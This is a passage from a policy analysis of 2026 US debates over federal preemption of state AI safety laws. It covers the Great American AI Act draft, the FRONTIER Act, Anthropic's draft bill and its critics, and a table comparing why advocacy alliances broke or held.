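By early December 2026, neither company that endorsed the employees' letter had turned against it. Both had done more than it required, and OpenAI's release of a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, that autumn was consistent with the letter, which called only for readiness. For the same reason, the companies' continued support is weak evidence that the alliance is strong. The alliance has not yet had to choose a limit that would burden one partner more than another.

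Their proposals already differ, since Amodei wants a law and OpenAI proposed standards for developers to share. A waiting period would probably be hardest on the company that relies most on its own models for research, and a cap on perplexity would bind the company with the best model first. Neither company has campaigned against the other's proposal, so they have not split, but a bill in Congress could make them choose. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend its delay if he was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

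## Federal preemption and the split among AI safety supporters, 2026

Months before Amodei and Altman published their proposals, members of Congress were negotiating a more limited deal. The federal government would impose duties on the companies that build the most capable models, and in return states would lose the power to enforce some of their own AI laws. The alliance that defeated the ten-year moratorium in 2025 had never had to agree on what it would accept in exchange for preemption, because the moratorium offered its members almost nothing. In 2026 they received several real offers, and people who worried about catastrophic risk disagreed over whether to accept them.

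### Ceilings and floors

A preemptive federal law can set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more than federal law does, or a floor, which overrides weaker state rules but lets stricter ones stand.

New York's RAISE Act, for example, gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Suppose Congress passed a law with a 15-day deadline, the usual one under California's SB 53. If the federal law were a ceiling, New York could no longer enforce its shorter deadline, and a developer could wait 15 days before telling any government. If it were a floor, the developer would still have to report to New York within 72 hours. Utah has no such rule, because a bill with a 15-day deadline failed there in 2026. People in Utah would gain the same protection either way, so they have less reason than New Yorkers to care which kind Congress passes.

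Companies care whether a federal law sets a floor or a ceiling. Under a floor, a developer that sells one model throughout the country would have to meet the strictest state's deadline, much as it does without a federal law. A ceiling gives it one set of rules, which may make federal duties worth accepting.

A ceiling can also be narrow, covering only incident reports, or broad, covering everything a state could require of a developer. Most of the bargaining in 2026 was about how broad the ceiling should be, until November, when one of the main bill's two lead sponsors proposed a floor.

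### Child protection in exchange for preemption

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His administration then made the first offer, a framework for legislation published on 20 March 2026 and described in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). The framework asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", and to protect children, intellectual property and households facing higher energy costs. It opposed any new federal body to write rules for AI.

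Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had made and then abandoned a deal on the 2025 moratorium, led a bill that combined preemption with protections for "children, creators, conservatives, and communities".

The White House was appealing to the moratorium's most sympathetic opponents but offering little to people worried about losing control of advanced AI. A child-safety group could win a national law it wanted, but only by helping to remove state laws its allies relied on. The framework would have let states keep enforcing laws "of general applicability", including ones that protect children, but a state law written specifically about chatbots and minors might not have qualified.

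The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil-liberties group, called the framework "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Child-safety advocates still opposed preemption that summer.

The administration also pressured states directly. In February it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's AI bill and considered it "unfixable", Broadband Breakfast reported in *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill, by Republican Doug Fiefia, had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In May Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a milder law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Groups that refused a federal bargain therefore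 couldn't assume the state laws they defended would survive.

### The June draft

On 4 June Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft, which legislators publish for comment before they introduce a bill. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan wrote that the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her.

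The draft applied to developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, with annual revenue above $500 million. They would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and disclose their risk assessments before releasing a new model. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), they would also have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Violations could cost $1 million a day.

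In exchange, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, though they could still regulate how people use one. The federal duties would expire on the same date unless Congress renewed them.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and a new Illinois law, SB 315. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted that the draft didn't distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it. The draft would also have overridden a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. AI ethics scholars had been asking for that kind of disclosure since 2023, and the draft's safety duties would not have replaced it because they dealt with catastrophes.

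Two industry groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Opponents of the draft included the labour federation AFL-CIO, the consumer group Public Citizen, and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which had fought the moratorium. Before the draft came out, Americans for Responsible Innovation was already running advertisements in Massachusetts that urged Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

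On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter warning that the technology industry would "almost certainly weaponize" the clause in court. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said later that year.

These opponents had different objections. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, called "any attempt to tie the hands of states" in protecting workers unacceptable, as MeriTalk reported in *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to loss of control and said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Steinhauser wanted more federal protection in exchange for preemption, so a stronger draft could win him over without satisfying Shuler, who was defending the states' authority.

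### Why one supporter of federal rules opposed the draft

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank Institute for Law & AI, wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft was the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but "net-negative as written".

He supported the federal duties mainly because they would build federal expertise. He thought AI might pose extremely serious national-security problems within ten years, and possibly within two. In that case the federal government would have to act, because it has far more money and expertise than any state and is constitutionally responsible for national security. No government can build expertise in a few months, so he wanted Congress to begin immediately. The draft would have given a small Commerce Department office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, $100 million a year and turned it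 into something close to a regulator.

Bullock argued that state laws were weaker than they looked. xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing a bare outline of its safety practices, and California has no realistic way to demand more. Illinois will require audits, but developers pay the auditors, who will be tempted to compete by causing them the least trouble. Illinois gave no agency explicit power to set standards for the auditors. The draft would have let federal officials license auditors, revoke licences and set a minimum standard for safety plans.

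Bullock objected mainly to the phrase "specifically regulating". No existing preemption law uses it, so nobody could be sure how courts would interpret it. Some commentators thought it would preempt only the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, but he expected a court to interpret it more broadly. He was willing to give up those three laws in return for strong federal versions of the same rules, an exchange he called one-to-one preemption. He predicted that if the draft clearly did only that, an overwhelming majority of the AI safety community, along with other opponents such as child-safety advocates, would probably support the bill or become neutral.

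He also wanted better protection for employees who report dangers even when no law has been broken, and a clear penalty for a developer that ignores its auditor's findings.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan soon tried roughly what Bullock had suggested. On 23 July they and four other House members introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which contained the safety rules from the June draft. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes a bill that would preempt state law on only three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, rules for people and companies that use AI, protections for minors and rules for government purchasing.

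The duties depended on a company's size. Any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to publish a report when it released the model. A developer with revenue above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI development would have to publish a safety plan and undergo a yearly audit. The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, would have to hire a licensed outside evaluator to assess their precautions continuously.

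The FRONTIER Act also included a new emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to order a company to suspend a model. He could do so if he found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly that it might soon contribute to killing or seriously injuring 50 people or to $1 billion of damage. The order could also cover a model that the company was still developing or using internally. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

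Within a week Trahan's office published *What They're Saying*, a collection of praise from nine organisations. They included the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that liked the bill's light touch, and Secure AI Now, which wanted strong federal standards. Bullock called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 53, called it "very much a step in the right direction" but said important issues remained. Sponsors' offices choose favourable quotations, but some of the people quoted had criticised the June draft.

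Public Knowledge, a consumer-rights group that had opposed the June draft, also supported the bill. Lori Trahan's office said the bill had met the group's central concern by letting states keep their powers over child safety, privacy and consumer protection.

Under the June draft, many groups might have lost their state laws in return for rules that mainly interested safety groups. The laws that the FRONTIER Act would override were mostly ones that safety groups had campaigned for, so largely the same people would lose and gain. Its exemptions were also simpler than those in Ted Cruz's 2025 compromise.

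Some safety groups still objected:

- Americans for Responsible Innovation pointed out that the preemption no longer had an end date, so states would lose these powers permanently.
- The same group objected that the developer would decide whether to release a dangerous model, by comparing benefits and risks. It credited the bill with giving the government a way to halt deployment afterwards.
- The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which otherwise welcomed the bill, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.
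- *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post in favour of the bill, warned that nothing tied the preemption to the federal duties. If a court struck down the transparency rules, the states would still be barred from writing their own.

Another sentence or two could fix the last two problems, but an end date is harder to settle. Companies value federal rules more if they are permanent, while state power matters most to people who expect AI to change faster than Congress acts.

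Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, drafted a separate bill on catastrophic risks, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a House hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and that a combined package could reach the floor in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, thought disclosure and outside audits could move quickly because both large developers and safety advocates supported them.

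### Anthropic's draft bill

Among the large developers, Anthropic had the strongest record of defending state laws. It lobbied Congress to reject the moratorium (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*) and endorsed SB 53. In a policy framework published in June 2026, it argued that Congress should not preempt state law without "a rigorous federal regime" at least as strong as the framework's strongest measures.

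In October Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* summarises the report. Developers would have to write safety plans, publish reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Independent evaluators would assess developers periodically and would have 72 hours to tell the department if they found an imminent danger. In exchange, the bill would override state and local rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, which make up most of SB 53.

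Much of this resembled the FRONTIER Act. The main differences, drawn from accounts of the Anthropic draft by Business Today, Bullock and Calvin, were these:

| Subject | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | The Secretary of Commerce, by an order that the developer can then contest | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request |
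| Outside evaluators | Must hold a federal licence | Must register with the department |
| Power to write detailed rules | A new Under Secretary, who must write three sets within 180 days | Almost none |
| State powers overridden | New duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Rules on the same three subjects, and apparently some orders to suspend a model |

Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that a judge could block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. A model likely to kill three people would therefore stay on the market. The criticism is fair, but it applies almost equally to the FRONTIER Act's emergency power. Both bills also prevented other federal agencies from halting a model on these grounds.

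Mowshowitz quoted Calvin and other critics soon after the Politico report. Calvin wrote that he had felt "viscerally angry" at several points while reading the draft and that passing it would leave people less protected than they already were.

Calvin thought two provisions were particularly bad in combination. One appeared to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model, even to prevent an imminent catastrophe, so that only the federal government could act. The other made the federal power very hard to use, because the department would have to show in detail why nothing milder than a suspension would work, and the court would not defer to its judgement. The draft also required the judge to consider how a suspension might harm the developer and others, but had no similar requirement for the harm of leaving the model running. If Calvin was right, the new law might have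 made it harder for a judge to stop a dangerous model.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who co-sponsored the RAISE Act, objected to the draft. He asked how anyone could watch the attack on Hugging Face and still think that a bill conceived in June was enough. He also wrote that the draft was weaker than the June framework and in places weaker than existing state law, for example in its reporting deadlines. He argued that it therefore failed Anthropic's own condition for preemption and should not have preempted any state law.

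Mowshowitz worried mainly about when Congress might pass it. He had been warning that supporters of preemption would pass a weak federal law in the lame-duck session, the weeks after the November elections when outgoing members could still vote and Republicans would still control Congress. Now a company with a reputation for caution was offering them a text. He would no longer have accepted even the FRONTIER Act's compromise, which he thought the summer's events had made obsolete.

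Bullock called Anthropic's draft "a pretty reasonable AI safety bill" and pointed out that no other leading laboratory had proposed one. He credited it with improving on the FRONTIER Act by employing auditors continuously and giving them better access to information. He also saw a respectable reason for its weaker shutdown power and lack of rulemaking power, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse such powers.

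But Bullock thought new bills should go further than the FRONTIER Act, because opinion had moved towards safety after July. He found it "kind of wild" that the government would not license the evaluators. Anthropic might trust itself to choose a strict evaluator, he wrote, but it would also have to trust OpenAI to do the same.

### Anthropic's account

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied within days. Mowshowitz reprints most of his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that a few congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted. He said some of the company's ideas, including those in Amodei's September essay on pacing, were too new to put into legal language. He then addressed four criticisms.

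He said that preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the federal law replacing the state rules should generally be stronger and broader than those rules. The company would revise the draft to make clear that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He added that some members of Congress would not pass any AI law that left the states entirely free.

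Cimino defended the requirement for a judge by comparing it to emergency powers over unsafe workplaces and chemicals. He argued that a power to halt a model needs protection against abuse, but that the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are an ordinary danger, whereas a mistake with advanced AI might be irreversible. He wanted officials to suspend the model first and argue in court afterwards, which is roughly how the FRONTIER Act would work.

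Anthropic had taken the thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion from California law, and Cimino said it was probably time to reconsider them. Mowshowitz complained that the Hugging Face attack would have fallen below them. That is a good argument against using the thresholds to decide when a court may act. It is weaker as an argument that developers could keep such incidents secret, because Cimino said the draft required them to report any model that broke out of containment and reached outside systems.

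He also said the company had updated the draft after the summer to let a court halt a model that a laboratory was using only internally. Mowshowitz called this a big improvement on earlier rules. Cimino promised proposals on evaluators, including ways to stop companies from shopping around for a lenient one, and on adjusting the pace of the whole industry. Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, outlined a federal law considerably more ambitious than the draft.

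By the standard used for the other episodes, this was a disagreement about the next step. Anthropic still supported transparency rules, and it had said since 2024 that federal rules would be better in principle. But its draft would have overridden a law that it and Encode had both supported, and Encode's lawyer thought the draft would make people less safe. Anthropic had shown the draft only to congressional offices. The dispute became public when Politico obtained the draft and Anthropic confirmed that it was the company's own.

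### Beliefs and commercial exposure

Part of the dispute was over how far to trust the executive branch, and Anthropic had particular reasons not to. The administration had barred the company from Pentagon contracts in February. On 12 June the administration used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models, which in practice forced the company to withdraw them for nearly three weeks. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Mowshowitz, concluded that the company was "terrified" of an executive that could stop it "at the drop of a hat". Few others had a business at stake, though Bullock acknowledged that anyone who distrusted the Trump administration might share the fear.

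Distrust of the president explains why the draft put a judge between the Commerce Department and the developer, but not why the states should lose their power to suspend a model. Someone who fears one powerful authority would normally want the others to keep their power. That provision looks more like the work of a company that wanted fewer authorities able to stop it, though it may also have been careless drafting. Bullock noticed several clear mistakes in the text, and Cimino promised to revise the preemption language.

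The disagreement about urgency was mostly about beliefs and political judgement. Bores and Mowshowitz thought the summer's events had raised the minimum that a law should do. But urgency can also be a reason to accept a weak law. When the FRONTIER Act was introduced, Lori Trahan's office reported that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who sponsored it, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and wanted a bill that could "actually pass this Congress", even though he did not think it perfect. Waiting for the next Congress made more sense to people who expected the Democrats to win the elections and thought the most dangerous systems were still more than a few months away.

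Commercial interests explain the dispute over evaluators better than beliefs do. A licensing scheme would stop developers from hiring the least demanding evaluator, but every developer, careful or careless, would have less trouble without such a scheme. A single national rulebook would also benefit any company that sells in all 50 states. Mother Jones reported that Anthropic had spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, which shows how much the company cared about the outcome but doesn't explain its reasons.

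None of this proves that Anthropic put its business first. Its critics had no commercial interest in the rules, so they could insist on strict ones without losing money. Their motives are therefore easier to trust, but they weren't necessarily better judges of what Congress would pass.

### The switch to a floor

The elections on 3 November gave the Democrats at least a 259–173 majority in the next House and a 56–44 majority in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that replaced the ceiling with a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal one would stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also widen incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the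 changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

Riker's size principle predicts something like this. Trahan had accepted preemption to win Republican support in a Republican House, and once her own party had the votes, she no longer needed that support there. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and any bill that Trump vetoes needs two-thirds of both chambers. Trump's administration had asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which a floor would do very little to provide. Trahan may therefore need the partner she dropped.

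The revision would largely meet the complaint by Americans for Responsible Innovation that the July bill permanently restricted what states could do. Safety groups would no longer have to choose between federal and state duties, but the industry would lose its main reason to accept either. In *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), Broadband Breakfast reported that the full text had still not appeared by 29 November and asked whether a floor would leave companies with the same patchwork of laws as before.

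Courts would also have to decide what counts as "more protective". A state law might set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than the federal law but define an incident more narrowly, and it isn't obvious which law is more protective.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes a debate among three people in Washington on 1 December. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said that preemption was "not really an objective" for its own sake and that companies wanted one consistent standard. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them, leaving courts to resolve any direct conflicts. Fiefia, the Utah Republican, would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over children's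 safety, deepfakes and fraud.

Fiefia had won a seat in Utah's Senate and planned to reintroduce his bill there in 2027. It would require safety plans and incident reports from developers of the largest models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would probably have overridden most of it, but Utah could enforce the bill under Trahan's revision if a court found it stricter than the federal law.

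## Which conditions went with a break

By early December 2026, six of the alliances in these disputes had broken. Five others had stayed together through decisions that could have divided them, and three had not yet faced such a decision.

The theories published before 2023 and the episodes themselves suggest six conditions that might separate the alliances that broke from those that held:

1. Different core beliefs: the partners disagreed about which harms mattered most or who should have authority.
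2. Harder text: a general statement or position led to binding rules. An alliance that began with a bill does not meet this condition.
3. Unequal cost: the shared aim or its next step would have substantially restricted one partner, or companies it wanted to protect, and spared the others.
4. Weaker opponent: the opponent or threat that had pushed the partners together receded.
5. Separate deal: somebody offered one partner terms that the others would not get.
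6. No joint work: the partners shared no organisation or campaign team and had not been on the same side before.

| Outcome | Alliance | Different core beliefs | Harder text | Unequal cost | Weaker opponent | Separate deal | No joint work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broke | Pause letter; Musk launches xAI, 2023 | Yes: which harms matter | No: no law followed | Yes: only developers would pause | No: the race went on | No | Yes: most only signed |
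| Broke | EU Council position; France, Germany and Italy reverse, 2023 | Yes: regulate models or only uses | Yes: postponed duties became specific | Yes: French and German start-ups | No: no common opponent | No: Spain's offer covered everyone | No: they negotiate constantly |
| Broke | Extinction statement; OpenAI opposes SB 1047, 2024 | Yes: state or federal authority | Yes: one sentence, then a bill | Yes: laboratories would face audits | No: no common opponent | No | Yes: most only signed |
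| Broke | Moratorium's opponents; Blackburn's compromise, 2025 | Yes: federal or state protection | No: a bill from the start | No: she had no AI business | No: it was close to passing | Yes: exemptions for children and artists | Unclear |
| Broke | SB 53's supporters; Anthropic's draft bill, 2026 | Yes: who may stop a model | Yes: a principle on preemption, then a draft | Yes: the bill would regulate only Anthropic | No: preemption still threatened | No: it wrote its own terms | No: same side in 2025 |
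| Broke | FRONTIER Act; Trahan drops the ceiling, 2026 | Yes: state authority | No: a bill from the start | No: companies would pay | Yes: Republicans lost Congress | No | No: two texts written together |
| Held | EU campaign for model rules, 2022–25 | Yes: bias or catastrophe | Yes: letters, then a law | No: companies would pay | No: lobbying continued | No | No: joint texts since 2022 |
| Held | SB 1047's sponsors, 2024 | Yes: catastrophe or corporate power | No: a bill from the start | No: companies would pay | No: opposition grew | No | No: joint sponsors |
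| Held | Moratorium's opponents (organisations), 2025 | Yes: jobs, children, catastrophe | No: a bill from the start | No: state safety laws came later | No: it was close to passing | Yes: the same exemptions, refused | Yes: mostly new allies |
| Held | SB 53's sponsors and supporters, 2025 | Yes: catastrophe or corporate power | No: a bill from the start | No: Anthropic already complied | Yes: far fewer opponents | No | No: two had sponsored SB 1047 |
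| Held | RAISE Act's two sponsors, 2025–26 | No: none on record | No: a bill from the start | No: companies would pay | No: veto threat | No: same terms for both | No: same party |
| Untested | Mozilla's openness statement, 2023 | Yes: corporate power | No | No: it required nothing | Yes: no federal limits followed | No | Yes: most only signed |
| Untested | Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Yes: pause or lasting ban | No | No: nothing to give up yet | No | No | Yes: most only signed |
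| Untested | "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Yes: how soon to slow | No: only proposals | No: readiness is cheap | No | No | Yes: rival companies |

Some of these rows are judgement calls. Altman signed the extinction statement as an individual, but he runs OpenAI, so the company's opposition to SB 1047 counts as his. The Council's members are unusual partners because they are governments. Trahan had released only a summary of her revised bill by the end of November, so that break is provisional. Blackburn counts once, although she left two sets of partners in two days. The dispute over open weights has no row because most open-science advocates had never allied with catastrophic-risk groups. The milder disagreements about the FRONTIER Act are part of the same dispute as Anthropic's draft.

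### Differing beliefs and the timing of a break

Partners disagreed about core beliefs in all six alliances that broke, but also in four of the five that held. The fifth was between the two Democratic legislators behind the RAISE Act, who disagreed about little. Disagreement about core beliefs was therefore almost no help in predicting which alliances would last.

Differing beliefs can't explain when a break came, because most of the differences were there from the start. Anthropic had preferred federal rules in principle since 2024, but it spent 2025 on the same side as Encode and clashed with it only in October 2026, over the draft bill.

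The same thing has happened in other movements. *Social movement coalitions* (Van Dyke and Amos, 2017), a review of several decades of sociological research on how such alliances form and end, cites Kretschmer's study of Feminists for Life, a group that opposed abortion. The group had worked with the National Organization for Women on the Equal Rights Amendment and against domestic violence, at a time when feminist organisations seldom discussed abortion. After Roe v. Wade, abortion became a central issue for feminists, and Feminists for Life had increasing difficulty finding partners, even though its own view of abortion had not changed.

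Another explanation is that some partners had not yet settled their beliefs when they joined. *How new issues become polarized* finds early bipartisan support among legislators for AI policy, including some of the more controversial kinds of regulation. It attributes this to the field being new, with no established party positions, no clear definitions of the problem and no settled coalitions. If that is right, legislators such as Trahan and Obernolte may have discovered their differences while working together. The explanation doesn't work for the organisations, several of which had published their positions years earlier.

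Differing reasons can even help an alliance grow. Van Dyke and Amos cite Haydu's study of the campaign for clean food in the late nineteenth century. Its members included Western farmers who feared big business in the East, temperance campaigners who thought impure food led to drinking, and the National Consumers' League, which argued that women had to protect their households. Haydu concluded that these varied interpretations helped make a broader coalition possible. The opponents of the AI moratorium closely resemble the clean food campaigners.

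Many of those opponents acted together again in 2026. More than 130 groups, including the Service Employees International Union and the Center for Biological Diversity, signed a letter against the Great American AI Act, according to Orlando Advocate's *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill*. Demand Progress, which convened them, had also campaigned against the earlier moratorium attempts. Public Citizen, another signatory, complained that the draft did nothing about discrimination in housing and jobs, youth mental health or market concentration, as CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reported. Safety groups that opposed the draft raised different objections.

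Arguments inside a movement are also too common to show, by themselves, which alliances are about to fail. The sociologist Robert Benford studied nuclear disarmament groups in Austin, Texas, and called their internal arguments "frame disputes". Members disagreed about what the problem was, what should be done, and how to describe reality to attract the most support. According to Benford and Snow's (2000) summary of his findings, these disputes were pervasive, affected how the groups dealt with one another, and both harmed and helped the movement. The 2023 argument over whether to speak of "powerful digital minds" was partly a dispute of this kind.

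Core beliefs are also hard to observe. The best evidence that the French government disagreed with its partners about regulating models is the paper with which it broke from them, and a belief inferred from a break can't explain that break. Public statements are an imperfect guide too. Aerang Nam's *How policy beliefs shape advocacy coalitions in energy policy* summarises a study of conflicts over offshore wind power, in which how many beliefs members of the same coalition expressed, and how strongly, depended on their organisation.

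The line between core and secondary beliefs is also blurry. *Instruments as Belief-Driven Entities* argues that policymakers attach values to policy instruments, so the ACF's tiers may not be strictly ranked. In debating whether a judge or the Commerce Department should suspend a model, Anthropic and its critics treated a seemingly procedural detail as a question of who should hold power over AI.

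### From a statement to a law

A general statement or position led to binding text in three of the alliances that broke and one of those that held. The one that held was the European campaign for rules on foundation models, which went from open letters to an adopted law without a public split. Vague agreements are probably at risk when someone drafts the details, and the extinction statement is the clearest example. But three other alliances broke without moving from a general position to binding text.

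Van Dyke and Amos offer a reason why drafting a bill, which takes many meetings, might break an alliance more easily than signing an open letter. They conclude that loose, occasional alliances need little shared ideology, while groups that meet often and plan together need much more. One of their examples is a formal anti-war coalition in the Netherlands, whose members argued over strategy and framing until they were less able to mobilise people. A literature review for the Public Welfare Foundation (2025) draws the same distinction.

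The Californian sponsors do not fit this argument well. Their core beliefs differed and they worked together more closely than almost anyone else in these disputes, yet their alliance held. Selection may explain part of this, because organisations that could not work together on a bill would probably never have agreed to sponsor one.

Widening a cause to attract partners can also create internal conflict. Benford and Snow report two studies in which movements that extended their message to new issues had more disputes over ideological purity, efficiency and "turf". SB 1047's sponsors added CalCompute, the public computing cluster, without such conflict. Adding a clause to a bill is less demanding than asking every member to adopt a new description of the problem.

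### Who would pay

Four of the six alliances that broke would have put a substantial burden on one partner and spared the others, while none of the alliances that held would have done so. Of the six conditions, this one differed most between the alliances that broke and those that held.

Musk signed a letter asking for a pause, but a pause would have restricted him once he owned a laboratory. OpenAI, unlike the scientists who signed the extinction statement with Altman, would have had to pay for SB 1047's audits. France and Germany had start-ups to protect when they turned against rules on foundation models. Anthropic was the only party to the 2026 dispute whose products a federal agency could have suspended.

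Opponents of SB 1047 often said openly that it would hurt them. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led the opposition, wrote that start-ups, small businesses, researchers and academics had described how the bill would damage "their own interests" (CalChamber 2025). The chamber wanted to show how broad the opposition was, but it had no reason to invent a motive that makes its allies look selfish.

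Membership partly explains the contrast. In the alliances that held, most members were campaigners or legislators asking the government to regulate somebody else. They had no models to audit and would not have to obey the rules themselves, which gave them one fewer reason to split.

Anthropic complicates this pattern because it opposed the moratorium and endorsed SB 53 in 2025, though it would have to obey the state laws that both campaigns protected. Neither position burdened it much at the time. The governors of California and New York had not yet signed their states' safety laws when the Senate voted on the moratorium, and SB 53 mostly required practices the company already followed. But whether a burden is "substantial" is a judgment, and if these burdens counted, two of the alliances that held would also have had unequal burdens.

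The two remaining breaks involved politicians, Blackburn and Trahan, who would not have paid anything under an AI law. Unequal cost was present in every break only if political costs count as well. Blackburn was resisting her president's budget bill, and House Democrats rejected Trahan's first draft within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

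A definition of political pressure loose enough to cover everyone who left would also cover several people who stayed. Sarah Huckabee Sanders opposed the moratorium as a Republican governor. A White House of Doug Fiefia's own party categorically opposed his Utah bill, and he went on to win a Republican primary against a sitting senator by 69.5 per cent to 30.5, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

### Interests as a kind of belief

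The evidence on cost supports Schlager's old argument that the ACF should give self-interest a larger role. In *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy*, Pechmann and Hinkel summarise their 2026 article, in which they treat self-interest as part of the belief system.

They use "material beliefs" for an actor's beliefs about short-term benefits to itself or its own group, and "purposive beliefs" for its beliefs about longer-term goals that benefit society more widely, such as a clean environment. One organisation can hold both, and the two can agree or conflict.

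The study covers the years 2000 to 2021 and concerns the roughly 1.6 million tonnes of munitions dumped in German waters after the Second World War. For years a single coalition maintained a policy under which the authorities removed munitions only when there was an immediate danger. Material beliefs, such as the pursuit of money or political influence, helped keep that policy in place. Competing coalitions later formed. By 2021, the actors' interests had come to fit environmental goals, and people with different motives were campaigning together for systematic clearance.

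Applied to AI, this suggests that a company will stay allied with campaigners as long as its interests agree with its stated purposes. SB 53 suited both Anthropic's interests and its stated purpose, whereas a federal power to suspend models served that purpose but threatened its business. France's reversal after Mistral's arrival fits this pattern.

This approach doesn't require anyone to judge whether a company is sincere. But almost any alliance can be described afterwards as a convergence of interests, and any break as a divergence. To avoid this, an analyst has to establish a partner's interests before the outcome is known. Regulatory costs can usually be estimated from the text of a bill, but political influence is much harder to assess in advance.

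Interests do not fully explain the breaks either, since SB 1047 divided companies that would have had similar duties. Interests seem to explain which partners were likely to leave, and beliefs help to explain which of them did. Campaigning organisations have interests too. Benford and Snow cite Valocchi's finding that the American civil rights movement settled on the language of rights partly through struggles over funding and access to political elites. In the six AI breaks, however, each partner who moved was a company, a politician, a government or Musk, who was starting a company.

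Pechmann and Hinkel dispute the ACF's assumption that groups with a public purpose speak less freely than groups with an economic one. Economic groups may be more cautious about voicing economic beliefs than beliefs about the public good, and public-purpose groups may do the reverse. If this is generally true, what AI companies say about public safety reveals little about their commercial interests.

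### Opponents, side deals and earlier cooperation

The remaining three conditions are rarer in the AI record, and none of them separates the two groups well.

The common threat weakened in one alliance that broke and one that held. Trahan needed Republican votes less after the November elections, and changed the bill. SB 53's sponsors stayed together even though they faced much weaker opposition than SB 1047's had. In July 2025 the Assembly Privacy Committee (2025) named only two groups as outright opponents, while the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies were asking for amendments.

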